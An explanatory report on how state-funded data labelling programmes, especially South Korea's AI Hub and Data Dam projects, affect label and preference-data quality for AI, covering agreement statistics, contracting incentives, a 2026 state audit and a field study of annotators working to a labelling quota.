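# How state-funded data labelling programmes affect the quality of human feedback for AI

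## Labels, preferences and the chain from ministry to annotator

Data labelling means attaching human judgements to raw data so that a machine learning system can learn from them. An annotator might outline the pedestrians in a photograph, transcribe a recording, mark a comment as abusive, or pick the better of two chatbot answers. Companies and governments both buy a great deal of this work. In a state-funded labelling programme, a public body pays for people to label data for training or testing AI, often because small firms and universities could not afford the data on their own. South Korea and China have the most visible programmes. Some of the money now pays for the comparisons, demonstrations and safety examples that developers use to align language models, which means training them to behave as their makers and users intend.

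The quality of labels from a state-funded programme depends partly on who does the work, what they are paid and what instructions they receive. It also depends on contracts, since there are usually several organisations between the ministry that pays and the annotator.

### How a label trains a model

Artemova, Tsvigun and colleagues (2024), in *Hands-On Tutorial*, call labelled data the main means of supervising systems that learn. Suppose a classifier sorts comments into abusive and acceptable. It gives one comment a probability of 0.3 of being abusive, but the annotator has marked it abusive. The training procedure computes a penalty, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the annotator's label (here −ln 0.3, about 1.20), and slightly adjusts the model's weights to reduce it. Over many thousands of comments, the classifier learns to imitate the annotators. The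 procedure doesn't check whether the labels are correct, so if the annotator had clicked the wrong button, the same step would have trained the model to classify this comment as acceptable.

Some labelling errors are normal, even in datasets that researchers have long treated as standards. *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (Klie, Eckart de Castilho and Gurevych, 2023) collects error estimates for several of them. The estimated share of wrong labels is about 6 percent in the test portion of CoNLL-2003 (names in news text), similar in the image collection ImageNet, 24 percent in TACRED (relations between people, places and organisations) and perhaps as high as 30 percent in GoEmotions (emotions in online comments). A public programme that got 5 percent of its labels wrong would not be doing badly by comparison.

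Sorting comments works because someone can list the classes in advance, but nobody can write such a list for "a good answer". Developers therefore ask for a preference comparison, in which an annotator sees two or more answers to the same prompt and chooses the best. In the standard method, described by Lambert (2025) in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, developers train a language model to follow instructions, fit a reward model to human comparisons, and then use the reward model's scores to guide further training. The method relies on people being able to tell a good answer from a bad one more easily than they can write a good one.

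The reward model gives each answer a score $r$. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the probability that answer A is chosen over answer B is the logistic function of A's score minus B's.

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the difference is 1 and the probability that the annotator chooses A is about 0.73. A difference of 3 gives 0.95, and equal scores give 0.5. Adding ten points to both scores leaves the probability unchanged. Training then works as it did for the comments. If the annotator chose A, the penalty is −ln 0.73, or about 0.31. If the annotator chose B, the penalty is about 1.31, and the training step raises B's score and lowers A's by more than it would have moved them in the other direction had the annotator chosen A.

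*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that fitting a reward model is logistic regression on score differences. A reward model is thus a classifier whose items are pairs, and much of what researchers know about bad labels in ordinary classification has a counterpart here. For instance, random annotator errors shrink the score gaps that the model learns.

The analogy has limits, which matter when the evidence comes from image or speech projects. A photograph of a pedestrian shows a pedestrian whatever else is in the dataset, but Lambert points out that a chosen answer only has to be better than the alternative on the screen, and both may be wrong. The model also implies that careful annotators will sometimes disagree. If the true scores of two answers differ by one point, and two careful annotators choose independently according to the formula, they agree with probability 0.73² + 0.27²,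 or about 61 percent of the time. An agency should expect that figure on close preference pairs, though it could reasonably suspect carelessness if it saw the same figure on traffic signs.

Preference data also goes out of date, because developers want comparisons between answers from the model they are currently training or a closely related one. Lambert describes a typical private contract in which a vendor delivers weekly batches over about six weeks, and the early batches serve mainly to calibrate the instructions. A tender with a single delivery date in December suits labelled photographs better than preference data. According to Lambert, models now write most demonstration answers, but the leading laboratories still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage.

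### Reliable labels can be wrong

Reliability is how consistently repeated or independent labelling of the same item gives the same result, and validity is how well a label captures what the project was meant to capture.

In an invented example, five annotators compare two answers to a question about taking ibuprofen with the blood thinner warfarin. Answer A calls the combination harmless in four tidy paragraphs, while Answer B warns about the risk of bleeding in two blunt sentences. None of the five knows any pharmacology, the instructions ask for the more helpful answer, and all five choose A. Agreement is perfect, and five more people with the same instructions would probably choose A too, but the label is wrong on the point that matters to the patient. A reward model trained on many such labels will give high scores to long, confident answers. Lambert lists verbosity and formatting habits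 among the known distortions in real preference data.

Klie and colleagues treat reliability as necessary but not sufficient for validity. Nobody can measure validity directly, so project managers measure reliability, and careful ones also have people who know the subject inspect the labels. Low agreement between annotators is just as risky to interpret as high agreement, because it can come from careless annotators, vague instructions, or a question on which reasonable people differ. Project managers cannot tell which from the agreement figure alone.

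Inter-annotator agreement is how often annotators give the same label to the same item. The raw percentage flatters any project in which one label is common, because two people who nearly always click "safe" will match most of the time without reading anything. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed share of matching labels, and $p_e$ is the share that would match by chance if each annotator kept their own label frequencies but assigned the labels at random. Suppose two annotators mark the same 100 chatbot answers as safe or unsafe.

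| | Annotator 2: safe | Annotator 2: unsafe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator 1: safe | 80 | 10 | 90 |
| Annotator 1: unsafe | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Total | 85 | 15 | 100 |

They match on 80 + 5 = 85 answers, so $p_o$ is 0.85. By chance, both would choose "safe" with probability 0.90 × 0.85 = 0.765 and both would choose "unsafe" with probability 0.10 × 0.15 = 0.015, so $p_e$ is 0.78. Kappa is 0.07 / 0.22, or about 0.32, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. It is this low because the two annotators agreed on only five of the 20 answers that at least one of them called unsafe.

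If unsafe answers were about as common as safe ones, with 45 joint "safe" labels, 40 joint "unsafe" labels and the same 15 mismatches, raw agreement would again be 85 percent, but $p_e$ would fall to 0.50 and kappa would rise to 0.70. Both datasets would equally meet a contract target of 85 percent agreement, even though their kappas differ. This is a particular hazard for safety data, where the most important label is often rare. In preference work the two answers usually appear in random order, so each annotator picks the first about half the time and kappa reduces to $2p_o - 1$. The careful pair who agreed 61 percent of the time would have a kappa of about 0.21.

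Cohen's kappa only measures agreement between two annotators who label all the same items. Larger teams whose members don't all label every item need a related measure such as Krippendorff's alpha, which Klie and colleagues describe as more versatile but harder to interpret.

### Gold items, overlap and piece rates

A gold item is an item with a known answer that a manager mixes into the work to measure an annotator's accuracy. *Best Practices for Managing Data Annotation Projects* (Tseng, Stent and Maida, 2020), a guide from the financial-data company Bloomberg, recommends that gold items make up at least 5 percent of the work, look like everything else in the queue, and change regularly. Gold items suit tasks with strict right answers. For preference comparisons, managers usually have to build them from pairs in which one answer is clearly better, such as a correct and an incorrect solution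 to the same sum. Such pairs catch annotators who are not reading, but they don't test judgement on close calls well.

Overlap is the number of annotators who independently label each item. It exposes disagreement and allows aggregation, which combines several labels into one by vote or statistical model. An overlap of three takes roughly three times as much labour as an overlap of one. Overlap loses its value if annotators confer, because their matching labels are no longer independent.

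Tseng and colleagues expect piece rates, which pay per accepted item, to encourage speed, and flat rates with quality targets to encourage care. This is the judgement of experienced project managers rather than an experimental result. Klie and colleagues warn that annotators may game whatever measure a bonus depends on. For example, an annotator who has learned to recognise the gold items can save their attention for those.

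### From ministry to annotator

Private developers disclose little about the people who label their data. *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025) surveyed the public documentation of six families of language models and found limited detail on how developers select and train annotators. Public tenders leave more records. Jo's *AI Training Data Construction Project Officially Launched* reports that, at a launch ceremony in 2020, South Korea's science ministry joined a single agreement on working conditions with its managing agency, the lead contractors, the crowdsourcing firms, crowdworkers and the association in charge of quality control.

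Usually, a ministry obtains a budget and passes it to a managing agency, which writes the call for proposals, picks the winners and supervises them. The winner is typically a consortium of technology firms and an organisation that owns raw data, such as a hospital or a broadcaster. A labelling company or platform inside the consortium recruits the annotators. Finally, a verifier carries out the acceptance check, which the delivered dataset must pass before the public body pays for it or publishes it. One organisation can fill more than one of these roles. For example, the labelling company CrowdWorks led a winning consortium in July 2026, according to *CrowdWorks, Inc. Wins Contract for AI Hub Inference Data Project* (Shin, 2026).

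| Party | What the money is for | What it can observe about quality |
|---|---|---|
| Ministry | Meeting policy aims within a budget | Totals: datasets, volumes, spending, hires, pass rates |
| Managing agency | Running the call and supervising contractors | Progress reports, site visits, the verifier's findings |
| Consortium | Delivering an agreed volume by a deadline | Incoming batches, its own inspections, models it trains on the data |
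| Labelling company or platform | Supplying finished items | Time per item, accuracy on gold items, agreement between annotators |
| Annotator | Labelling, for a piece rate or a wage | The item itself, and which labels were guesses |
| Verifier | Testing the delivery against agreed targets | Finished files and a sample of labels, but little of how people made them |

People higher up this chain know less about label quality. A platform with decent software can see that someone labelled 400 items in an hour, and Tseng and colleagues advise managers to track labelling speed because undue speed can explain poor labels. But the platform need not pass this record on unless the contract requires it, and a consortium paid to deliver volume on time has no obvious reason to volunteer it. Economists call this a principal–agent problem, in which the party that pays cannot see the effort of the party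 that works.

The acceptance check is the public body's main remedy, and its value depends on what the verifier checks. The Korea Radio Promotion Association's *2025년도 방송영상 AI 학습용 데이터 구축 사업 공모안내서* (2025), a call for labelled broadcast video, required each contractor to deliver at least 5,000 hours of processed data, with an image counting as ten seconds and a text as one second. Contractors proposed their own targets for format, diversity and accuracy, which a committee and a designated verifier could review and adjust. A script can test most of the checklist, such as whether files open, whether the resolution matches the plan and whether each annotation has the right fields. But a person generally has to check "semantic accuracy", which is whether the content of the labels is right. Contractors also had to train or fine-tune a model and report its performance before and after. This comes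 closer to testing whether the data is useful, although the contractor runs the test.

Checking labels takes time, so verifiers inspect only a sample. A verifier who inspects 50 labels and finds two errors can report an error rate of 4 percent, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 to 14 percent. With 2,000 labels and 80 errors, the range narrows to about 3 to 5 percent. Klie and colleagues found that even academic dataset builders tend to inspect too few items to support the error rates they publish.

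The timing of payment also affects a contractor's incentive to deliver good data. The Korea Radio Promotion Association planned to pay 70 percent of each grant in August and the remaining 30 percent in October, after an interim review and site visits. The final evaluation came in December, after the full grant was due to be paid, so the agency's leverage was the threat of reclaiming the money. A later call for lecture recordings, the Ministry of Science and ICT's *독자 AI 파운데이션 모델 프로젝트 공동활용 데이터 지원사업(2차) 공고문* (2026), is stricter. The contractor receives the balance only after final quality verification and any repairs, and pays for an outside re-inspection if the data fails.

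Verifying training data has become a business in its own right. The Korean association that checks public datasets has hired a private company, Alchera, to check their semantic accuracy, according to Venture Square's *Alchera Performs Quality Verification of Large-Scale AI Training Data*. Asia Economy's *Bituen Completes Quality Inspection of AI Training Data* describes a quality-management firm that worked inside three consortia and helped them prepare for the association's inspection. Such preparation may produce better labels or just labels that fit the checklist, and an outsider cannot tell which from the pass rate alone.

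### What the programmes are for

Ministries usually buy labels for more than one reason, and one is to supply data to industry. Digital Today reported that the Korean ministry would release the results of a 2026 call for reasoning data on a public website, AI Hub, for companies, research institutions and start-ups to use freely. If supplying industry were the only aim, a ministry should identify the data that firms lack and hire whoever labels it best, even if that meant hiring only a dozen radiologists.

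The goal of creating jobs has the opposite effect. Jo reports in *Starting Tomorrow* that during the pandemic the ministry required contractors to hire at least 2.4 people directly for every 100 million won (then roughly 90,000 US dollars). It also favoured bids that opened the work to any citizen through crowdsourcing. Tying hiring to spending in this way rewards large numbers of simple tasks that a newcomer can learn quickly. Tseng and colleagues consider a crowd well suited to such work and would send complex or specialist material elsewhere. The jobs target therefore need not harm labels of street scenes, but it is poorly suited to tasks such as comparing two legal opinions.

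Regional development goals also constrain where the work is done. The same 2021 call set aside ten projects for the regions, and provincial governments competed for the money. Jeju announced that it had won 11 projects under a scheme whose stated purposes were innovation and job creation (Smart City Korea, 2022). A region may have advantages, such as local speech or farms to record, but it may also lack the specialists that a particular dataset needs.

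The 2026 call from South Korea's Ministry of Science and ICT serves teams building Korean foundation models. It restricts the workforce, including crowdworkers, to Korean nationals living in the country, with exceptions by approval. The restriction may well improve the validity of judgements about whether an answer is natural Korean or fits Korean law and manners, but for checking a proof it only shrinks the pool of annotators.

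With preference data, the choice of workers affects more than the error rate. Two competent annotators from different backgrounds can prefer different answers without either making a mistake, and Lambert lists as an open question whether paid annotators follow the instructions or their own values when the two diverge. A hiring rule written to reduce unemployment or favour one province therefore also helps determine whose preferences the reward model learns.

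## South Korea's public training-data programme, 2017 to 2026

South Korea's Ministry of Science and ICT spent more than 1.6 trillion won (about 1.1 billion US dollars) on 908 training datasets between 2017 and 2024, according to MLex's *South Korea's AI training-data push marred by duplication, quality gaps, audit finds* (2026). That comes to about 1.8 billion won per dataset. The programme expanded sharply in 2020, when the government also began using it to create jobs. Contractors started work while the ministry was still drafting its quality rules.

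### From AI Hub to the Data Dam

The ministry publishes the datasets on AI Hub. According to the OECD's *AI Hub* (2026), an entry in a directory of national AI policies, the ministry runs the site with the National Information Society Agency (NIA), which manages the programme. Researchers, students and smaller firms have been able to get data there since 2017. They can download most datasets as files or fetch them through a programming interface, but must use a separate "Safe Zone" for restricted ones.

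In 2020 the programme became a core part of the Digital New Deal, the government's plan for digital investment and jobs during the pandemic. Officials called the data-gathering effort the "Data Dam" because companies were supposed to draw on the stored data like water from a reservoir. Jo reported from the launch ceremony that September that the work began with 292.5 billion won from a supplementary budget and that the government planned to spend 2.5 trillion won by 2025. By then the ministry had picked 584 companies and institutions to build 150 types of data. Cha gives a target of 1,300 types by 2025 in *Government Launches 2nd Call for AI Training Data Construction Project*. The ministry had 908 datasets at the end of 2024, so it would have needed nearly 400 more in the final year to reach that target.

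The first big release began in June 2021, when the ministry and NIA started publishing 170 types of data from the 2020 round, 480 million items in total. Koo breaks them down by field in *Ministry of Science and ICT Opens 110 Additional AI Training Data Types*.

| Field | Types of data | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Voice and natural language | 39 | Korean dialects |
| Healthcare | 32 | Cancer diagnosis images |
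| Autonomous driving | 21 | Road driving videos |
| Safety | 19 | Images of ageing facilities |
| Vision | 15 | Sports motion videos |
| Agriculture, forestry and fisheries | 14 | Livestock behaviour videos |
| Land and environment | 12 | Images of forest species |
| Other | 18 | Fashion product images |

The 19 safety datasets concern the safety of structures and facilities, not teaching a chatbot to refuse dangerous requests. The work behind the examples is mostly transcribing, classifying or outlining, and an inspector can usually check the result against the recording or picture. None of the examples is a preference comparison. The record of this round is therefore good evidence of how a ministry manages large-scale labelling, but much weaker evidence of how well its annotators would judge a chatbot's answers.

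### Labelling as public employment

The programme had run for about three years when the ministry began to class AI training data as a jobs project, with the 2020 supplementary budget, according to Cha (2021), in *62% of 'Digital New Deal' Workers Earn Less Than 500,000 Won Monthly*. The pandemic had put people out of work, and large numbers of people can do labelling from home. Cha reported that when the ministry announced another round of projects in May 2021, it mentioned women returning from career breaks and young job-seekers in particular.

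Kim Young-sik, an opposition member of the National Assembly, released an analysis of ministry data on who did the work. From September to December 2020, the projects engaged 38,882 people, of whom 31,395 (81 percent) were crowd workers and 7,487 were direct employees in jobs such as development and design. The crowd workers averaged 41 hours a month, and 75 percent of them earned less than 500,000 won (roughly 450 US dollars) a month. In the first eight months of 2021, 9,157 of the 14,198 participants were crowd workers, and the share earning under 500,000 won fell to 49.7 percent.

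Kim presented the earnings as a sign of poor-quality jobs. They were low for anyone who needed a full income, but they don't show that the hourly pay was low. Someone who earned 500,000 won for 41 hours of work made about 12,200 won an hour, well above the 2020 minimum wage of 8,590 won. At the minimum wage, a person would have had to work 58 hours in a month to earn 500,000 won, so most people who worked around the average number of hours would have fallen below Kim's threshold even if they were paid the legal minimum.

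The figures don't show that the pay was good, either. The 41 hours is an average over all the crowd workers, including the quarter who earned more than 500,000 won, and Cha's article doesn't break down hours by earnings. Someone in the other 75 percent who made 250,000 won in 41 hours would have earned only about 6,100 won an hour. Counting the workers in that position would require each person's hours and earnings. The piece rate for each task would also help in assessing label quality.

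The headline figure of 62 percent may also be too low. Kim's analysis gives 62.4 percent as the share earning under 500,000 won from September 2020 to August 2021, which looks like the simple average of the figures for the two periods, 75 and 49.7 percent. The 2020 period had more than three times as many crowd workers as the 2021 period, and weighting by those numbers gives about 69 percent.

Kim also complained that about 40 percent of the crowd workers in 2021 already had a job. This is a reasonable objection to a scheme meant to help the unemployed, but it has little bearing on the quality of the data. An employed nurse who labels medical images in the evenings may well label them better than an unemployed person with no medical background.

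#### How much time there was for each item

Time spent per item is a better guide to quality than monthly earnings, and these figures allow a rough estimate of it. If all 31,395 crowd workers had worked 41 hours in each of the four months, they would have worked about 5.1 million hours in total. Spread over the 480 million items published from the 2020 round, that is less than 40 seconds of crowd work to collect, label and inspect each item.

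This figure does not measure the actual time spent on any dataset. An item could be a single video frame or a long recording, direct employees did some of the work, and software may have drafted some labels. Some people probably worked for only part of the four months, which would lower the total. Still, an average of 40 seconds leaves little time for more than one person to routinely label the same item, though it might be plenty for tagging a photograph of a bottle. It would be far too short for preference comparisons, where an annotator may need several minutes to read two long answers and check a claim in each.

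Time may have been more of a constraint than money. If the crowd workers averaged 500,000 won a month for all four months, their total pay would have been about 63 billion won, roughly a fifth of the supplementary budget for the data. Average earnings could have been somewhat higher or lower, but on this estimate the ministry could have paid to have all the crowd work done twice by adding about a fifth to the budget. It would have been harder to find another 31,000 people before the end of the year, or to persuade the existing ones to work twice the hours.

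Direct hiring in 2020 came to 7,487 people, or about 2.3 for every 100 million won based on Kim's spending figures. This was close to the ministry's pandemic minimum of 2.4.

### A quality standard written during the work

On 5 October 2020, about a month after contractors had started work, the ministry announced a draft quality standard. Jo, in *'Core of Data Dam' Development of AI Data Quality Standard Proposal*, reports that the ministry was already applying the draft to the 150 types of data in the supplementary budget. The ministry planned to publish a detailed guide for developers and officials by the end of the year, and expected a standards group within the Telecommunications Technology Association (TTA) to adopt the final version of the standard by June 2021, the month the first data from the round went public. Contractors therefore designed their tasks and trained many of their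 annotators before the guide existed.

The draft defines quality as how far data has properties such as diversity, accuracy and validity, so that it provides "useful value to users". It sets requirements for each stage of the work. A set of photographs of household waste, one of the kinds of data in the 2021 release, can serve as an example, though the details here are invented.

During collection, the contractor must gather diverse, factual data in a suitable file format and resolution. For the waste photographs, this could mean pictures taken in many homes and in different lighting, sharp enough to tell glass from clear plastic. If all the photographs came from one clean studio, careful labelling would not make a model work on an actual bin.

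The next stage, refinement, removes duplicates and personal information. The contractor would delete near-identical shots and blur the name and address on a discarded parcel. For chatbot data, the contractor would delete repeated prompts and any telephone numbers users had typed.

The third stage is labelling, for which the draft requires a classification system and a label specification. The contractor has to decide whether a yoghurt pot with a foil lid counts as plastic or metal, or gets two labels, and how closely an outline should follow the edge of a crushed can. Many apparent annotator errors come from gaps in the specification. If it doesn't cover the yoghurt pot, two careful people may label it differently.

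Finally, inspectors check the finished data for validity and other properties. The TTA did this for the Digital New Deal projects and hired Alchera to check semantic accuracy. After the checks on the 2020 round, the ministry and NIA had the problems found in a preliminary review fixed, then released the data in batches. Koo reports that they also gave users until September 2021 to request improvements.

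This arrangement has two strengths. The organisation that inspects the data is separate from the consortium that builds it, and users can find faults that the inspectors missed. A firm that trains a model on road videos, for example, will look at far more of them than an inspector who samples a few hundred.

The standard's main weakness is that it is so general. The ministry wanted one text to cover language, medicine, driving, farming and manufacturing, so the requirements had to be broad. Jo's account of the draft includes no pass marks or sample sizes. A rule that labels must be "accurate" means little until someone decides how many errors are acceptable and how many labels to inspect. Those numbers should surely differ between a tumour outline and a tag on a fashion photograph. If contractors propose their own targets, as the 2025 broadcast-video call allowed, a dataset can also pass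 because its target was easy.

The requirements on diversity, duplicates, personal information and clear instructions matter as much for preference data as for photographs. The accuracy requirement is harder to apply, because careful people can disagree about which of two responses of similar quality is better. Jo doesn't list having several people label the same item, or measuring inter-annotator agreement, among the requirements. These would be the obvious additions for preference comparisons. An inspector would want several independent choices on at least a sample of pairs, and a separate check for factual mistakes.

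Inspectors could also check the work that produces the finished files. Song, Jang and colleagues (2024), in *Audit Inspection Method for Data Quality of Generative AI Information System*, propose checking the procedure at each stage of data building, the documents and data it produces, and the results. The value of this checklist depends on contractors keeping work logs and handing them over.

### The complaints of 2021

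Legislators soon questioned whether the checks were working. In October 2021 Hong Seok-jun, from the same opposition party as Kim, attacked the Data Dam at a parliamentary audit of the ministry. Koo (2021) reports his accusations in *Poor Operation of Data Dam... Inefficient Collection and Lack of Control Tower*.

The accusation most relevant to quality, made by the legislator Hong, was that short-term part-timers did the labelling after only one or two hours of training, so nobody could be sure the data was properly verified. Koo's article gives no source for the figure and no error rate. The accusation is plausible for some projects, since a workforce of more than 30,000, much of it new to the job and working about ten hours a week, would not usually get long courses. Whether an hour or two is enough depends on the task. Most adults can learn to draw boxes around cars in that time, but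 nobody can learn to read a cancer scan that quickly. Cha notes that specialist companies had to handle fields such as healthcare and autonomous driving. If they used their own trained staff, Hong's figure is of little use for judging those datasets.

The criticism would be more serious for preference data, because no short course would teach annotators enough pharmacology to catch the error in the invented ibuprofen example. A contractor could still meet a training requirement by teaching annotators only the software and the format.

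Hong also said that many datasets had gone two or three years without an update, and that start-ups were calling them practically unusable. If the complaint concerned AI Hub, it must have been about data from the programme's earlier, smaller years, because the datasets from the 2020 round had been public for less than four months. Age also matters more for some kinds of data than others. A dialect recording from 2018 is still a good recording of that dialect, but a set of street scenes may lack the electric scooters that have since appeared, and preference data becomes outdated even faster.

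His third complaint was that officials collected whatever suppliers had to offer and then told users to make do with it. He wanted them to find out what companies needed first. The ministry had taken a step in that direction some months earlier. According to Cha, it chose 25 of the 40 types of data in the May 2021 call after surveying demand among companies and public bodies in March and April. Asking firms what they want doesn't guarantee data they will use, since a firm loses nothing by asking for a free dataset.

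South Korea also had a data voucher programme, which began in 2019 and helped smaller companies pay for data or for processing it. The companies chose their own suppliers. A firm that does this has a direct reason to complain about bad labels, and it knows what the labels are for. The programme's budget peaked at 265.7 billion won in 2022 and then fell every year to 9.35 billion won in 2026, as Digital Today reported, while the ministry moved its support towards helping companies adopt AI more broadly. One drawback compared with AI Hub is that other firms don't automatically get to use the data a voucher pays for or find errors in it.

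Hong also wanted a Data Integration Support Center to coordinate the various bodies that were collecting data. The law on digital policy called for NIA to set up this centre, but NIA had not yet done so. Five years later, the state auditor reached a similar conclusion about coordination, with better evidence.

### The 2026 audit

South Korea's Board of Audit and Inspection published its report on public training data on 12 August 2026. The board had examined the science ministry, NIA, the Ministry of the Interior and Safety, and the Personal Information Protection Commission, the country's privacy regulator. MLex, a regulatory news service, summarises two main findings, overlapping projects and uneven quality.

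The auditors found that all 1,000 medical images of the mouth in a dataset from the privacy regulator were similar in training subject to part of a dataset from the science ministry. This overlap doesn't necessarily mean that the regulator copied files or that any label was wrong. Two independent sets of similar images could be useful, for example if a developer trained a model on one and tested it on the other. But the auditors attributed the overlap to weak coordination between agencies, so the public apparently paid twice without anyone having planned for that benefit.

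The TTA's inspections would have been unlikely to catch this overlap between agencies' projects. Under the 2020 draft, contractors look for duplicates while refining their own data. To catch an overlap in time, someone has to compare the agencies' plans before either signs a contract, because both have spent the money by the time an inspector receives the files.

The second finding, which concerns labels more directly, is that some public datasets were difficult or impossible to use for training because of annotation errors (wrong or missing labels) and file-matching errors. A file-matching error occurs when a label is not correctly linked to its data, which can easily happen because projects often store pictures and labels in separate files.

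Such an error can ruin a dataset even if every annotator did perfect work. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 photographs of mouths, arranged in random order, 100 show disease. After the 200th photograph, a script skips one label, so each later photograph gets the next photograph's label. Most healthy mouths are still labelled correctly, because the next mouth is usually healthy too. About 144 labels will be wrong, so the dataset is still about 86 percent accurate, but only about 28 of the 100 diseased mouths will have the correct label. A classifier trained on this data will be poor at detecting disease.

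A simple script can detect a missing file or an unequal number of photographs and labels. It may not detect the shift if the counts still match, so a person then has to compare some photographs with their labels. Agreement statistics computed before the error occurred don't help detect it.

This problem affects preference data in almost the same way, because it does not depend on what the annotators judged. Suppose annotators chose the better answer 90 percent of the time, but a fault attached a fifth of their choices to unrelated pairs. Those choices would match the better answer only half the time, so the better answer would be marked as preferred in only 82 percent of the records. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the score gap that the reward model learns would shrink from about 2.2 to 1.5. If an export script swapped the "chosen" and "rejected" columns, the reward model would learn to favour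 the worse answers in the affected pairs.

MLex's summary does not show how common these faults were. It gives no error rates and no count of the affected datasets, so anywhere from a handful to hundreds of the 908 datasets could have been broken. Without error rates, the results also cannot be compared with those that Klie and colleagues collected for research datasets. The auditors did establish that faults bad enough to prevent training got into published data.

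The summary also does not attribute the faulty datasets to particular bodies. It calls them only public datasets, and the audit covered several agencies. The remedies suggest that the science ministry's own data was at least part of the problem. The auditors told the ministry to strengthen pre-project coordination and common quality standards, and they told NIA to maintain data better after projects end. NIA runs AI Hub, so the last instruction would make little sense if the datasets published there were all in good order.

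The OECD's *Audit Reveals Poor Quality and Management*, an entry in a database of AI incidents, adds that essential data was missing and that there was no third-party verification. The entry is weak evidence because a language model wrote it. The verification claim is also hard to reconcile with the Data Dam projects, which the TTA inspected as an outside body. If the claim is right, it more likely concerns datasets that other public bodies built without outside inspection.

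The remedies suit these faults. A common standard could require every agency to check that labels match their files, and regular maintenance would let NIA repair or withdraw a dataset when users report a problem. However, the ministry had announced a common standard six years earlier, so announcing one was evidently not enough. None of the remedies in MLex's summary deals with annotators' pay, training or the number of people who label each item. It is therefore unclear from the audit how much of the trouble began with the annotators and how much with the people who handled the files afterwards.

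### Looking again at published data

In April 2026, before the audit came out, the ministry and NIA began the first full inventory of training data across the government, because each institution managed its own data and nobody had a clear overall picture, Digital Today reported. The privacy regulator would have needed roughly this kind of inventory before it commissioned its oral images.

In September the government also announced that it would recheck 150 published AI Hub datasets for personal information (이, 2026, *AI허브 공개 데이터 150종, 개인정보 다시 들여다본다*). These datasets had already been through one round of de-identification, the removal of details that could reveal who someone is. The recheck doesn't necessarily mean that the first round failed, since it may partly reflect higher standards. But it shows a limit of one-time acceptance checks, because removing a name from the copy on AI Hub doesn't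 remove it from copies that people have already downloaded.

The same institutions now check data for the country's national language models, and old worries about haste have come up there too. At the parliamentary audit in October 2026, critics said that NIA had built mathematics questions for testing these models on a rushed schedule and with too few reviewers, and NIA replied that outside experts had verified the questions (이, 2026, *독파모 수학 시험지 부실 지적…NIA "외부 검증 마쳐"*). NIA and the TTA did not receive the model teams' publicly funded training datasets until after the first stage of the competition, and then checked them for quality, personal information and harmful content before publishing 29 of them in August (최, 2026, *과기정통부, '독파모' 학습 데이터 29종 개방⋯1.56조 토큰 규모*). Checks at that stage can protect later users of the data, but not any model that a team has already trained on it.

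## What annotators did inside one Korean government project

An audit of finished files rarely shows what annotators were doing when a dataset went wrong. *A Labeling Task Design for Supporting Algorithmic Needs* (You, Park and colleagues, 2022) is a study of annotators at work on one of the science ministry's video-labelling projects from August to October 2020. The researchers analysed the log of labels, interviewed 32 people and read three months of one group's chat messages.

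The project aimed to produce 7 million bounding boxes, which are rectangles drawn around things in a picture, from 559 hours of broadcast news and entertainment. Annotators received clips at random, lasting from 2 seconds to 8.3 minutes. They drew a box around something and gave it one of 1,763 categories of object, action or situation. The software then tracked the object, so they only had to mark its position in the first and last frames. Each clip needed at least six labels, a number that You and colleagues call arbitrary.

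Six social enterprises (businesses with a social purpose) hired the annotators. One recruited mostly older people, and others took on women returning from career breaks, people with disabilities and North Korean defectors. The study covers 75 annotators from five of the enterprises. Their average age was 50, and nearly two-thirds were at least 55. They all had some training in early August, and managers reviewed their output and sent them notes almost every day. This is much more support than the hour or two of training that the legislator Hong Seok-jun complained about.

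The researchers left out the sixth enterprise, where people with developmental disabilities shared accounts, which made it impossible to trace a log to one person. It held 39 of the project's 114 accounts, so the results omit about a third of them.

### Six labels per clip

In a hypothetical news clip, a reporter stands in front of a parked van, a traffic light and a tree. The annotator draws a box around the reporter and labels him "male". He also qualifies for "the forties", "upper body", "necktie", "jacket" and "explaining", all of which were real categories in the project. Those six labels are enough for the annotator to move on without labelling anything behind the reporter. Labelling the van, the light and the tree would require drawing three more boxes and finding three more names in a list of 1,763.

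Some annotators described this shortcut in interviews. A 53-year-old woman said she preferred to "find objects which I could apply multiple labels", because she then didn't have to look for others. A 50-year-old woman felt lucky when someone with earrings, a necklace and glasses appeared, because she could reach the minimum quickly. Annotators could also apply several labels to a vehicle. After the project, the researchers showed 32 participants a picture of a truck, and 22 of them labelled the truck, then its wheels, then its number plate.

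The logs fit these accounts. When You and colleagues split the annotators into four groups by age and sex, "male" and "female" were the two most common labels in every group. Between 10 and 12 of each group's 15 most common labels described a person's sex, age, body, clothing, job or activity.

It is hard to say how much of this the six-label minimum caused, because the project had no clips with a different minimum to compare, and news programmes are full of people in neckties anyway. In the later test, participants also labelled background objects that were easy to name. For a picture from a TV show, the four most common labels were "female", "blouse", "book" and "bookshelf". The interviews are good evidence that annotators used the shortcut and why, but not of how much it changed the totals.

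Managers sometimes tried to correct the imbalance. One noticed too many labels for body parts and suggested an action label, "standing". You et al. present this as a way to restore variety, but it was also a tip for filling the quota, and it kept the annotator's attention on the same person.

#### Why an accuracy check can miss the problem

All six labels on the imaginary reporter are correct, so an inspector who checks whether each box's label fits would give the clip a perfect score. This check measures precision, the share of the labels given that are correct. It doesn't measure recall, the share of things qualifying for a label that got one. Recall for vans is zero, and if ten categories apply to the clip, its overall recall is 60 percent even though its precision is 100 percent.

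Missing labels matter because the usual way of training an object detector treats any region without a box as background. Suppose a van appears in 1,000 clips and annotators box it in 300. Training then teaches the detector to recognise the van in those 300 clips and penalises it for finding the van in the other 700. A check of the existing labels could still show no errors. To find the missing ones, an inspector would have to search a sample of clips for objects the annotators had skipped, which takes much longer than checking their boxes.

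The category list probably made the shortcut more attractive. The project started with 2,100 subcategories from official sources such as the national statistics office, then removed or replaced those that didn't suit the videos. Annotators complained that the final list separated pine, oak, juniper and spruce, though many pictures were too blurry to tell them apart, and that its only vessel was a ferry. Someone who spotted a fishing boat could search for a category that didn't exist or label another necktie instead. Many older annotators memorised the common labels each morning and kept them in a notebook beside the screen. This was sensible with 1,763 categories, but it would have favoured labels that were already common.

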